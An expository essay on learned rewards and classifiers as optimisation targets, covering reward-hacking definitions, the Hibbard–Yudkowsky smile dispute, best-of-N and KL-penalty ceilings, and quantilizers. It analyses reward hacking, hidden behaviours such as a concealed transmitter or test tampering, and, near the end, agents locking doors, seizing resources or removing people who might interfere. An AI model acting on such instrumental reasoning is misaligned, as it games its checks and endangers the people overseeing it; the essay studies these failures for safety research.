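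Whether a missing term in a score counts as overrating or underrating depends partly on how the preferences are written down. Suppose people describe the same preferences as a bonus of 20 for an intact vase, instead of a penalty for a broken one. Then r = t scores C and D correctly and underrates A, B and E by 20. Now ε is 0 and δ is 20, but their total is unchanged and the robot makes the same mistake. A graded reward must avoid overrating any outcome by much more than it overrates the best one. A classifier doesn't have this ambiguity, because 0 and 1 have fixed meanings.

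### Reward hacking and unhackable proxies

The bound is about the outcome that maximises the reward, but a training run may stop well short of the maximum, and nobody can predict where. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, therefore looked at every pair of policies that training might move between. Write J_u(π) for the average total intended value that a policy π collects, and J_r(π) for its average total learned reward, which they call the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

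J_r(π′) > J_r(π) and J_u(π′) < J_u(π).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the intended value. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. Ties don't count as hacking, so the definition seems to allow a simplified proxy that ignores some distinctions but never reverses one.

Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show how little a proxy reward can differ from the true reward before it becomes hackable. The house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because whenever it ranks one set of clean rooms above another, the first set is worth at least as much. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. A proxy that ignores differences in importance can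 also be unhackable or hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, which is worth more.

This robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also choose at random, with any probabilities, its reward can no longer be simplified safely. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are then unhackable only if they put all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's total reward is the sum, over situations and actions, of each action's reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action, with less weight on later steps. Each reward is therefore like an even slope over the space of these frequencies. Unless two slopes face exactly the same way or one is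 flat, some direction leads up one and down the other.

If a policy is just a probability distribution over outcomes, two non-constant rewards r and u rank all policies the same way exactly when r = a·u + b with a > 0. The strict definition of the graded requirement is therefore the weakest one that rules out hacking entirely.

The argument works wherever there is room for a small step in every direction, so it also applies to many restricted sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues give the examples of policies close to the best one and policies that almost always take the same action in a given situation. Skalse's later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, adds policies sufficiently close to a base policy. A KL penalty therefore cannot make an imperfect proxy unhackable, though it can limit how far the policy moves in a bad direction.

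One of their examples is very close to a classifier. An agent moves along a line on which the true reward is a smooth hump and the proxy is a step function, with a different value on each side of a threshold. Suppose three neighbouring positions are worth 0.1, 0.4 and 1 (the numbers are invented), and a classifier correctly accepts everything worth at least 0.3, giving a reward of 1 for accepted positions and 0 for the rest. An agent in the middle can stay there or toss a coin to move left or right. Staying has an intended value of 0.4 and a reward of 1, while tossing the coin has an average intended value of 0.55 and an average reward of 0.5. Staying earns more reward but has less intended value, so the pair is hackable even though the classifier has made no errors. The damage is limited, because an agent that gets the full reward always ends up somewhere worth at least 0.3, which is enough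 for people who would be content with any acceptable outcome.

For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that orders the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in the statement of that theorem. The original statement required only two policies that take actions with different frequencies, but two points always lie on a line, and along a line a reward can only rise, fall or stay flat. The theorem holds if the policies' frequencies do not all lie on one line, but it has little practical use. As Skalse's summary explains, the proxies it provides are essentially the true reward with a tiny change, so finding one requires already knowing the true reward.

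*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves a related result about systems that plan with a learned model of their environment. On large sets of policies, an imperfect model will almost inevitably rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the reward is exactly right. Meeting the X-and-only-X requirement for the reward would not protect such a system from errors in its predictions.

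Nearly every learned reward is hackable, but the theorem establishes only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training will find the pair or that the two policies differ by much. A score that is within 0.01 of the intended value everywhere is usually hackable, yet by the one-sided bound a system that maximises it loses at most 0.02. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it treats the two directions of error alike. A dishwashing robot's reward, for example, counts as hackable because it gives a low score to solving climate change, which the robot was never going to do. Underrating of that kind is harmless for the same reason that most false negatives are. They make an exception for simple behaviours with a low proxy reward and a high true one, because a policy might pass through these early in training. Both rewards would then rise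 together, and developers would come to trust the proxy before the true reward falls.

They nevertheless concluded that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". They recommended training a policy on such rewards in a controlled setting and then validating it before release. The advice to validate is sound, but the conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because safety in the ordinary sense depends on the size of the errors and on how hard the system searches.

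In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition closer to that ordinary sense. They consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, since nobody would choose any other kind. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy, and a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does this. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, and proves that the rewards its method repairs are not hackable in this sense.

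The vase example also meets this definition if the base policy is careful. Suppose the untrained robot chooses A, B and E 33% of the time each, and C and D half a percent each. Its average intended value is about 6.5, and the correlation between tidiness and intended value is about 0.39. Tidiness looks like a reasonable reward because the vase breaks only once in a hundred attempts, but maximising tidiness lowers the intended value from 6.5 to −10. If the untrained robot chose all five plans equally often, the correlation would be negative, and the developers would have noticed the problem before training.

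## Can examples teach a machine the right category?

Suppose people had scored only plans A, B and E, the three that leave the vase intact. For those plans, intended value equals tidiness (7, 8 and 5), so a regression model could fit every score perfectly by measuring only tidiness. It would then overrate plans C and D by 20. Yes-or-no labels have the same problem. If A and B are labeled good and E is not, the rules "tidiness of at least 7" and "tidiness of at least 7 and an intact vase" both fit all three labels.

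The developers could add examples with broken vases, but the robot may later make plans that differ from the examples in some other way. There is an old dispute about whether a capable enough learner would fill such gaps the way people want. It began with a proposal to make machines love us.

### Hibbard's recogniser of human happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001), of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed an alternative to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He argued that laws are always ambiguous, and worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes", so he preferred to give machines the right values. Developers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines had learned permanently into a far more intelligent machine, which would get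 positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were unhappy.

The recogniser could give a yes-or-no answer or a graded score. Hibbard also suggested using predictions of people's future happiness, health and wealth as values, and these come in degrees. However, he warned against reducing values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

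Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would fill the galaxy with smiling faces, each a few molecules across. Hibbard (2006), in *Re*, his side of an email exchange that June, called this scenario inconsistent because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to tell a smiley from a human being. He also thought it unfair to judge the proposal by the failures of primitive neural networks, since he had never said which learning algorithm the machine would use.

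Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. A computer can tell two pictures apart by comparing their pixels. To classify them, it has to sort them into groups, such as "smile" and "not a smile", and nothing in the pictures determines which groups people want. A superintelligence would notice that a molecular smiley differs from a smiling person, but it might still put both in the group that earns reward. In his view, even a neural network the size of a planet would make the same mistake if it had the same examples.

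Hibbard replied that people depend on agreeing with one another about classifications, and that they very clearly agree that a molecular smiley is not human. He argued that if a machine is rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications, a sufficiently intelligent one will learn to classify as they do. This is a better argument than the charge of inconsistency because it gives a source for the missing information. It doesn't work for the 2001 proposal, in which developers fix the recogniser before the intelligent machine exists, so nothing the machine learns later can correct it. But Hibbard had already given up that part by 2006, when he wanted the machine to keep learning to recognise people and their emotions, and he said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper.

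Hibbard's revised design, from 2004, had two layers. Human agreement would reinforce the machine's definition of happiness, and happiness under that definition would reinforce its other behaviour. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, since the machine could now build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!". If the rule for detecting agreement counted the speakers, the machine might collect its reward from them even while correctly predicting what people would call happiness. Hibbard's consensus helps only if the reward tracks what people really agree on, which is another category the machine has to learn.

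Later readers have disagreed about what Yudkowsky was claiming. Some think he meant that a superintelligence would understand what people want and not care. Others think he doubted that developers could teach the category from labelled examples at all, and his 2008 statement that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication" supports this reading. The claims are compatible, but the second is the one that bears on a learned reward, because having the right category elsewhere in the system does not correct a reward model that has the wrong one.

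### Why labels leave the category open

Two years after the emails, Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, set out his answer at length. It amounts to this argument:

1. Many categories fit any set of labelled examples.
2. They agree on those examples and disagree about cases that nobody labelled.
3. A learning method chooses between them by its inductive bias, which is its built-in preference for some rules over others, and this may not match what people had in mind.
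4. A system that optimises for the learned category also searches among the unlabelled cases.
5. Therefore it may produce outcomes that fit the learned category but that people would reject.

The first two premises follow from counting. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A category is any division of these into members and non-members, which makes 2 to the power of 2^65,536 categories. Labelling one picture rules out exactly half of them. Half of the remaining categories include any given unlabelled picture, so without some inductive bias the labels give no information about new cases.

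The same holds for a graded score. If every picture gets a whole number from 0 to 10, one score from a person rules out ten elevenths of the candidates, which is more than a yes-or-no label does. But the remaining candidates are still spread evenly over all eleven scores for each picture nobody has scored.

The learner then finds the right category only if its bias suits the task. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story that he had never managed to trace and that may not be true. Army researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then classified another 100 test photographs without error, but the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to detect the weather. Their test could not reveal this because the test photographs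 had the same flaw. Yudkowsky pointed out to Hibbard that the same photographs and labels would have been fine if the army had wanted a weather detector.

His version of the smile problem has three smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. The machine later encounters galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smileys. One category that fits the examples includes the molecular smileys, and another excludes them. People choose the second because they know what they want the category for. Someone sorting paintings, for example, would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though the smile is made of paint.

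Some new cases depend on considerations that didn't affect the old labels. Yudkowsky imagines showing a machine pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, and then asking whether it is murder to switch off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so whoever labelled the pictures never had to consider the question. Better learning methods can't recover a judgment that people had not yet made, and scoring the pictures from 0 to 10 wouldn't have recorded it either.

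The third premise has weakened since 2008. Yudkowsky mocked the idea of training a network to play chess from examples of won and lost games, and one later commenter thought this had aged badly. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, included a network that picked moves without searching ahead. This network alone won 85% of its games against the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ranked as a good amateur. Another commenter replied that search was a major part of AlphaGo's design. Even so, networks clearly can learn complicated categories from examples. Unlike happiness, though, Go has rules that give the right label for every finished game, however strange, so a program can play millions of unfamiliar games against itself and learn from all of them.

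The fourth premise explains why the error might stay hidden for a long time. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Yudkowsky adds that even a machine that identified smiles perfectly would fail later, because once powerful it could wire human faces into permanent smiles and mass-produce them. More accurate labels would not correct that error, because it lies in the choice of smiles as the target.

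### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single one, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. But by 2022, image generators trained on photographs could produce pictures of people who don't exist without leaving out noses, and Grace saw this as evidence against Yudkowsky. She had once seen a generated face made of neon green goo, but she wrote that almost none from the same website were blatantly misshapen, and she displayed eight that she had not selected for quality.

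Grace also doubted that a learned value system has to match people's values exactly. People differ from one another, and one person might reach different values after different periods of reflection, so a range of values is acceptable. The question is then how close the machine's values need to be, and more data should bring them closer. She made an exception for systems that only pretend to have the values developers are training them to have, because such systems could end up with almost any goal.

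One critic accepted that AI systems can learn what a face is, but said that the most face-like thing they can produce isn't much like a human face. A machine-learning researcher thought this was confused. A generator turns random numbers into a picture, and setting all those numbers to zero, the most probable input, is a way to get its most probable output. The researcher did this with the generator StyleGAN2-ADA and got an ordinary face.

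They were describing different operations. If G is the generator and z a list of random numbers, sampling produces the picture G(z) without searching for a high score. The critic meant a search through possible pictures for the one with the highest c(x), where c(x) is a classifier's score for how much picture x is a face. That picture could be one that G would practically never produce.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one picture in a million is a mess of pixels to which the classifier wrongly gives its highest score. Someone who looks at a thousand samples has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. Best-of-N with a million draws has a 63% chance of including it, and selects it whenever it does. A search through all possible pictures always finds it. Grace's eight faces are good evidence about typical outputs, but the one-sided bound depends on the worst overestimate that the system can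 reach.

A defender of the critic's view applied the same distinction to essays. The most probable text under a language model is a single word or, after a correction for length, the same word repeated. Being able to produce typical essays is not enough to find a really good one, which also takes a reliable way to judge quality. A reward model has to make that judgment, and it is much harder to build one that stays reliable under an intensive search for high scores than one that is reliable on typical cases.

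One of Grace's defenders agreed that searching only for the highest classifier score works badly. The method resembles DeepDream, an older technique known for nightmarish pictures. This defender expected future systems to plan the way image generators draw, by combining a model of what is realistic with a classifier of what is wanted. Another reader thought Grace had meant only that learned models don't leave out anything important, and found that claim well supported even if robust classifiers are hard to build. Her argument counts against the fear that a machine will learn human values with a whole component missing, but it doesn't establish that anyone can safely maximise a learned score.

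The critic's request for the *most* face-like picture makes sense only if the output is graded, as a classifier's probability is. A strict yes-or-no reward is the same for an ordinary face and for the mess of pixels, so the search could return either.

### Asking people about the disputed cases

Asking people whether a molecular smiley counts as a smile would have been enough to choose between Yudkowsky's two categories of smile. In an online discussion of how machines could learn human values, one participant proposed that a system ask such questions routinely. It would find every reasonable-seeming generalisation, invent examples on which they disagree, and ask people about those examples until the remaining candidates agreed on what to do in the situation at hand. Machine-learning researchers call this active learning. A traveller in a foreign country learns local values in a similar way.

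The same participant therefore thought that teaching values to a machine is an ordinary problem of generalisation, meaning getting the right answer outside the training data. A system can't become generally intelligent without generalising well, so methods that do this for values should exist by the time anyone needs them. They don't have to be perfect, because the system only needs to detect when its models might not apply and then ask.

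The number of questions depends on the number of candidates. If each answer eliminates half the candidates, ten questions are enough to reduce about a thousand to one, and twenty are enough for a million. For all possible categories of Yudkowsky's black-and-white pictures, the procedure would take 2^65,536 questions, one for every picture. Active learning therefore works only after an inductive bias has produced a short list. The right category must also be on that list, because the questions can only select among the candidates listed.

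Developers can learn more from each question if the answers are graded. Suppose they suspect that a broken vase matters but don't know how much, and ask about plan C, which has a tidiness of 9. If the answer is "not good", they learn only that the penalty is more than 2, since a good plan needs an intended value of at least 7. If the answer is a score of −11, they learn that the penalty is 20. This assumes that people can give accurate numbers, which is hard for outcomes much less familiar than a broken vase.

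The other main participant in the discussion doubted that "generalising well" is one skill. A system that has learned to write the numbers from 0 to 20 in binary might recognise new handwriting for those numbers and still be unable to write 33, because that requires the rule behind the examples. Doing better than the people who supplied flawed examples is harder still. This participant also pointed out that a method generalises well because someone gave it suitable assumptions. One common technique makes image classifiers favour smooth boundaries between categories, which helps because the boundaries people want usually are smooth. For a machine to learn human values, somebody has to supply the corresponding assumptions about them.

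A more serious objection is that people's answers become unreliable in strange cases. Different moral theories agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but they recommend very different things when applied to the whole future. People who face such questions contradict themselves, have too little time to think, and sometimes say foolish things to protect their self-image. Active learning makes this worse because it selects the cases about which the system is most uncertain. The questions could drift towards the ones people answer worst, while the system still treats the answers as strong evidence.

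The proponent replied that this is the same problem, since people are now generalising beyond familiar cases, and that if no human judgment is good enough to rely on, nobody could build a safe system by any method. That is a fair point against demanding perfection, but it doesn't make people's answers to hard questions any better. The critic preferred a system that models people's mistakes and allows for them, which again requires assumptions about which answers are mistakes.

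Active learning seems to work best where people have a ready answer but never thought to give it, as with molecular smileys and broken vases. It can't produce an answer that people haven't worked out, as with life support in ancient Greece. It also doesn't detect a hidden Y, such as the cube program's phone signal, if the people answering see only the moves.

### Rejecting whatever is unfamiliar

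If people can't answer or nobody is available to ask, a classifier can reject the doubtful case. Taylor et al. included conservative concepts of this kind among the topics in their 2016 agenda. Arbital's example is the burrito machine described earlier. A simple classifier of this kind accepts an outcome only if it belongs to every candidate category that fits the labels. With Yudkowsky's two categories of smile, it accepts a new human smile and rejects the molecular smileys.

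If the intended category is one of the candidates, the rule has no false positives, because it accepts an item only when every candidate includes it. The rule requires less of the inductive bias than ordinary learning does, since the right category has to be among the candidates but the learner doesn't have to know which one it is.

A longer list is more likely to include the right category, but it also makes the rule reject more cases. If the list contains every possible category, then for any new case, some category on the list fits all the labels but rejects that case. The classifier would therefore accept only the exact examples that people had already labelled good. A burrito machine built this way would be safe, but it could only make burritos identical to its examples.

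The graded equivalent gives each outcome the lowest score that any candidate gives it. Suppose the candidates are tidiness, and tidiness minus 20 for a broken vase. Both fit the scores for A, B and E. The lowest scores for the five plans are 7, 8, −11, −10 and 5, so the robot chooses plan B. If the intended value is among the candidates, the lowest score is never higher than the intended value, so the system can choose a worse plan only by underrating a better one. Buckman and colleagues' penalty for uncertainty works on the same principle.

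This works only if the score has a fixed zero. If people only compare plans, saying that B is better than A and A is better than E, another candidate fits their answers just as well, namely tidiness plus 20 for an intact vase. That candidate never scores a plan below its plain tidiness score, so the cautious rule would use plain tidiness and choose D, which breaks the vase. Developers who use a graded reward also have to decide what score counts as refusing.

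In both forms, a cautious system gives up good outcomes because they are unfamiliar. This matters little for a robot that tidies rooms, but a cure for a disease would be unlike any example people have. One participant in the dispute over faces made the same complaint about systems that combine a classifier with a model of what is realistic. The participant argued that staying close to the familiar makes results more typical but worse, and that most good futures would probably look strange to us now. The participant also predicted that if developers trained an image generator on everything except faces and then used a classifier to steer it towards faces, getting good faces that weren't nightmarish would be very hard or impossible. Grace's defender replied that developers can retrain the generator on its own outputs, so that new things gradually become familiar. People would have to label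 those new things as well, or the reward would have the same gaps as before.

A conservative classifier can also only reject what looks unfamiliar in the data it receives. Hibbard's recogniser would receive faces, voices and body language. If a machine wired a human face into a permanent smile, the face might look much like the smiles in the training examples, and even a very cautious classifier would then accept it.

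## What an optimiser does with a yes-or-no reward

A classifier learned from examples will probably accept some bad outputs and reject some good ones. Under a yes-or-no reward, every accepted output earns a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't favour the good ones over the bad ones. How often a system ends up with a bad output then depends on which outputs the classifier accepts and how the system picks among them.

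### The ceiling on best-of-N

Let p be the share of the base policy's outputs that are good. Let α be the false positive rate, which is the share of bad outputs that the classifier accepts, and f the false negative rate, which is the share of good outputs that it rejects. Out of all outputs, a share p(1 − f) is good and accepted, and a share (1 − p)α is bad and accepted. The share of good outputs among the accepted ones is therefore

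p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)α).

Best-of-N keeps an accepted output whenever it draws at least one. If it draws several, they tie, and we can assume it picks one at random. The fraction above is then the probability that the accepted output it keeps is good. Drawing more outputs makes it more likely that at least one is accepted but doesn't change this fraction, which therefore limits how often best-of-N succeeds when N is large.

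| Share of good outputs p | False positive rate α | False negative rate f | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 |

The first and last rows have the same error rates, but good outputs are so rare in the last row that false positives outnumber them. Among 100,000 outputs, 100 are good, and the classifier accepts 999 bad ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies this to mathematical problems. An answer that passes after a model has failed repeatedly is more likely to be a false positive. Human experts who re-marked accepted answers found a higher share of false positives on problems that had taken more attempts.

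Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove what the success rate of best-of-N approaches as N grows in two special cases. If there are false positives but no false negatives (α > 0, f = 0), it approaches p / (p + (1 − p)α), which is less than 1. If there are no false positives (α = 0) and at least some good outputs pass, it approaches 1. They conclude that false positives cap the success rate, while false negatives only delay success.

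However, false negatives are harmless in the limit only when α is exactly 0. Otherwise they lower the ceiling too, as in the second row of the table. The ratio of good to bad outputs in the accepted set shows how much:

p / (1 − p) × (1 − f) / α.

Rejecting half the good outputs lowers the ceiling exactly as much as doubling the false positive rate, α. A stricter threshold therefore raises the ceiling only if it reduces α by a larger factor than it reduces 1 − f, the share of good outputs accepted. Agrawal and colleagues' proposed training method meets this condition for one model, whose false positive rate fell from 79% to 62% over four stages while its false negative rate rose from 4% to 14%.

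Adding more judges can make a classifier accept more wrong answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studied classifiers that take a majority vote among language models. In an invented example, each judge accepts any correct answer with probability 0.9. A fifth of the wrong answers are plausible, and each judge accepts those with probability 0.6 and rejects the rest. A single judge then has a false positive rate of 0.12. A majority of very many judges accepts every correct answer but also every plausible wrong one, so the rate rises to 0.2. If p, the share of all answers that are correct, is 0.1, the ceiling, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct, falls from 0.45 to 0.36. Iyengar found that real judges met the condition for this kind of harm on a set of mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

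Tests with few draws can hide the ceiling. Iyengar's exact formula multiplies the ceiling by 1 − (1 − a)^N, the probability that at least one of N outputs passes, where a is the share of outputs that the classifier accepts. The formula counts a run in which nothing passes as a failure. For the last row of the table, a run of ten draws succeeds 0.95% of the time, compared with 1.00% under a perfect classifier, so a developer who tried only ten draws would hardly notice the classifier's mistakes. With a thousand draws, the rates are 9.1% and 63%.

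An average value of p can also mislead. Iyengar reports that one language model solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The model's success rates on individual problems imply only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. The ceiling also varies between problems. If p is 0.199 for half the problems and 0.001 for the other half, the average is 0.1, but with α at 0.01 the average ceiling is 0.53 instead of 0.92.

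### The best policy under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leads to the same ceiling. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the base policy gives to output x, and π(x) the probability under the trained policy. Training tries to maximise

F(π) = E[r(x)] − β·E[log(π(x) / π₀(x))],

where E is the average over outputs from the trained policy and the second average is the KL divergence. To find the maximum, define a policy

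π\*(x) = π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(x) and substituting it into F gives

F(π) = β log Z − β·E[log(π(x) / π\*(x))].

The first term doesn't depend on π. The average in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π\*, which is never negative and is 0 only when the two policies are the same. So π\* is the best policy.

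For a reward of 0 or 1, the formula multiplies the probability of every accepted output by exp(1/β), leaves every rejected output as it was, and then rescales them all. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Last Loop*, derives the share of the new policy's outputs that pass:

a·exp(1/β) / (a·exp(1/β) + 1 − a).

All accepted outputs get the same factor, so they keep their relative odds. If one accepted program is twice as likely as another under the base policy, it is also twice as likely under the best policy. With a graded reward, the factor would be larger for outputs with higher scores. As β falls towards 0, the share of outputs that are accepted rises towards 1, and the policy approaches the base policy restricted to the accepted set. Best-of-N with ties broken at random approaches the same policy as N grows, so it has the same ceiling.

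The earlier example of the tidying robot shows how this differs from maximising a score. Before training, the robot chose C or D, which break the vase, in 1% of attempts and split the rest equally among A, B and E. A classifier that ignores the vase rejects only E, so a is 0.67. In the limit, the robot chooses A and B about 49% of the time each, and C and D about 0.75% each. The vase breaks in 1.5% of attempts, and the average intended value rises from about 6.5 to 7.2, whereas maximising tidiness lowered it to −10.

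In the limit, every accepted output is 1/a times as probable as before, so the KL divergence is log(1/a). The divergence is smaller for larger β. In the example from Beirami and colleagues, the divergence could never exceed log 2 because the base policy produces the good output half the time, so a = 1/2. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, also proves that the restricted base policy is closer to the base policy in KL divergence than any other policy that produces only accepted outputs.

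How far a given β moves the policy depends on a, the share of the base policy's outputs that pass. Under Dymetman's formula, β must be about 0.228 for 90% of outputs to pass after training if a is 10%, and about 0.455 if a is 50%. Dymetman therefore recommends that developers choose the share of outputs they want to pass after training and calculate β from it.

### How much more likely a hidden Y can become

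The best policy makes no output more than 1/a times as probable as it was under the base policy, where a is the fraction of the base policy's outputs that the check accepts. The same limit applies to any group of outputs, including all those that contain some hidden Y, even if nobody knows what Y is. Suppose the base policy puts a phone transmitter into one cube program in a million, and the check accepts one program in a thousand. After training, at most one program in a thousand contains a transmitter.

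The probability gets that high only if the check accepts every program with a transmitter. If it accepts a share b of them, the factor in the limit is b/a instead of 1/a. If a transmitter makes no difference to whether a program solves the cube, b equals a and the probability stays at one in a million. The true value of b is probably between a and 1, because when the base policy writes a working transmitter, it is probably writing competent code in general.

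This makes Yudkowsky's example much less worrying if training produces the best policy for a yes-or-no reward. But the bound gets weaker as the task gets harder. If only one output in a billion passes before training, a Y that appeared in one output in a million could appear in every output afterwards. The bound also applies to each output separately, so a developer who uses a thousand programs, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a transmitter, has a 63% chance of using at least one that contains a transmitter.

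### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a design based on the same calculation, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer ranks the actions in some base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top few percent (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The base distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them.

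Suppose some actions do harm that the utility function leaves out. If the quantilizer picks from the top tenth, no action becomes more than ten times as probable, so the average harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. For the top hundredth, the limit is a hundred times. Taylor also proves that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

With a yes-or-no reward, the restricted base policy is a quantilizer whose top share is a. Under the formal definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), outcomes tied at the threshold get probability in proportion to the base distribution. All accepted outcomes are tied, so choosing a smaller share gives the same policy. With a graded utility, a smaller share would mean more extreme actions.

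The designer of a quantilizer chooses the share, but with a classifier the share depends on how hard the task is. If only one output in a thousand passes before optimisation, someone who wants to stay within a factor of 100 has to accept that at most a tenth of the optimiser's outputs will pass.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected it. The paper also asks where a trustworthy distribution would come from and how anyone would choose the acceptable level of risk. Making the share smaller is tempting because it seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. Lowering β is tempting for the same reason, although with a fixed yes-or-no reward the factor cannot exceed 1/a.

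### When the bound fails

Without a KL penalty, there is no single best policy. Dymetman points out that every policy that produces only accepted outputs gets the maximum reward, including one that always produces the same output. If that output contains a transmitter, its probability has gone from one in a million to one. Some researchers still recommend dropping the penalty because they think it limits training on long chains of reasoning.

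A penalty may not be enough, because the network might be unable to represent the best policy. Dymetman demonstrates this with a policy that writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a classifier that accepts a sequence if its first and last digits match. About 35% of the base policy's sequences pass. The trained policy chooses the last digit based only on the middle one, so it can't reliably copy the first. Even with a penalty (β = 0.1), it wrote 000 about 97% of the time. The restricted base policy can write 000 at most about 51% of the time, because it gives about 49% of its probability to accepted sequences with a different digit in the middle. Smaller values of β made the trained policy collapse further onto 000. Dymetman expects the same mechanism in large language models, but calls this a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

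The bound is also of little use if the base policy already produces Y fairly often. If Y appears in one output in a hundred and a is 0.001, the bound is ten, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed one. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect Y to be rarer than this. A teacher may forget some possible failures when writing a reward, but ought not to leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. This is plausible when the base policy imitates people, but less so when it is a language model that has been through several rounds of training, any of which could have made Y common. If Christiano is right that training for X can produce a system that pursues Y, such a system could become the base policy for the next round.

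Some methods replace the base policy in the penalty with the partly trained policy during training. In an idealised case, Zhang proves that m replacements have the same effect as dividing β by m + 1. The bound still holds, because the limit is still the original base policy restricted to the accepted set. It no longer holds if the classifier changes between rounds. Three rounds, each with a new classifier that accepts one output in a hundred, could together make Y a million times as probable. Increases in probability compound similarly over a sequence of decisions, which may be part of why Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

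Finally, the result depends on how the developer breaks ties between programs that pass. Suppose the developer draws N programs and keeps the shortest one that passes. If a program with a hidden Y is shorter than any honest solution, perhaps because it tampers with the test, then best-of-N keeps it whenever it turns up, which is almost certain with enough draws. The 1/a bound no longer applies, because the developer has in effect added a graded score for length. A bonus for finishing quickly also adds a graded score, as did Yudkowsky's original reward for the cube, which counted moves as well as solved cubes.

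### Does a yes-or-no goal make an agent stop at enough?

Most actions in the world only make success more or less likely. When the reward is 0 or 1, the expected reward for such an action is its probability of success, which comes in degrees. A robot rewarded for tidying a room may therefore still gain from extreme measures that raise this probability, even though no more reward is available once the room is tidy. This incentive doesn't arise when an output settles the verdict by itself, as a finished program does.

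Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 if the room is tidy at six o'clock and 0 otherwise. If it tidies up and leaves, it succeeds with probability 0.99, since a child might come in and make a mess. If it tidies up and locks the door, the probability is 0.9999. A robot that maximises its chance of success therefore locks the door, and it can raise that chance further by hiding the key.

A KL penalty weakens this preference but doesn't remove it. In the formula for the best policy, each action's probability of success replaces r, so the odds of locking the door rather than leaving it open rise by a factor of exp(0.0099/β). With β at 0.1 the factor is 1.10, and with β at 0.001 it is about 20,000. As β falls further, the policy concentrates on whichever action is most certain to succeed, however rare that action was in the base policy, and the 1/a bound fails again.

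The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument using the example of a machine whose goal is to produce a million paperclips. The machine can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it always has a reason to count again and to acquire more resources for counting. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of a machine that gets a reward of 1 if at least one car is pink. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it even slightly more probable that at least one car is pink, that plan has the highest expected reward.

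One reply is that extreme measures can fail. A commenter on the online essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* suggested that an agent with a limited goal might make modest requests instead of trying to take over the world, because a takeover attempt would provoke opposition. This is a good reason to expect restraint from an agent that people can stop, but an agent that could easily defeat any opposition may, by the same reasoning, remove the people who might interfere.

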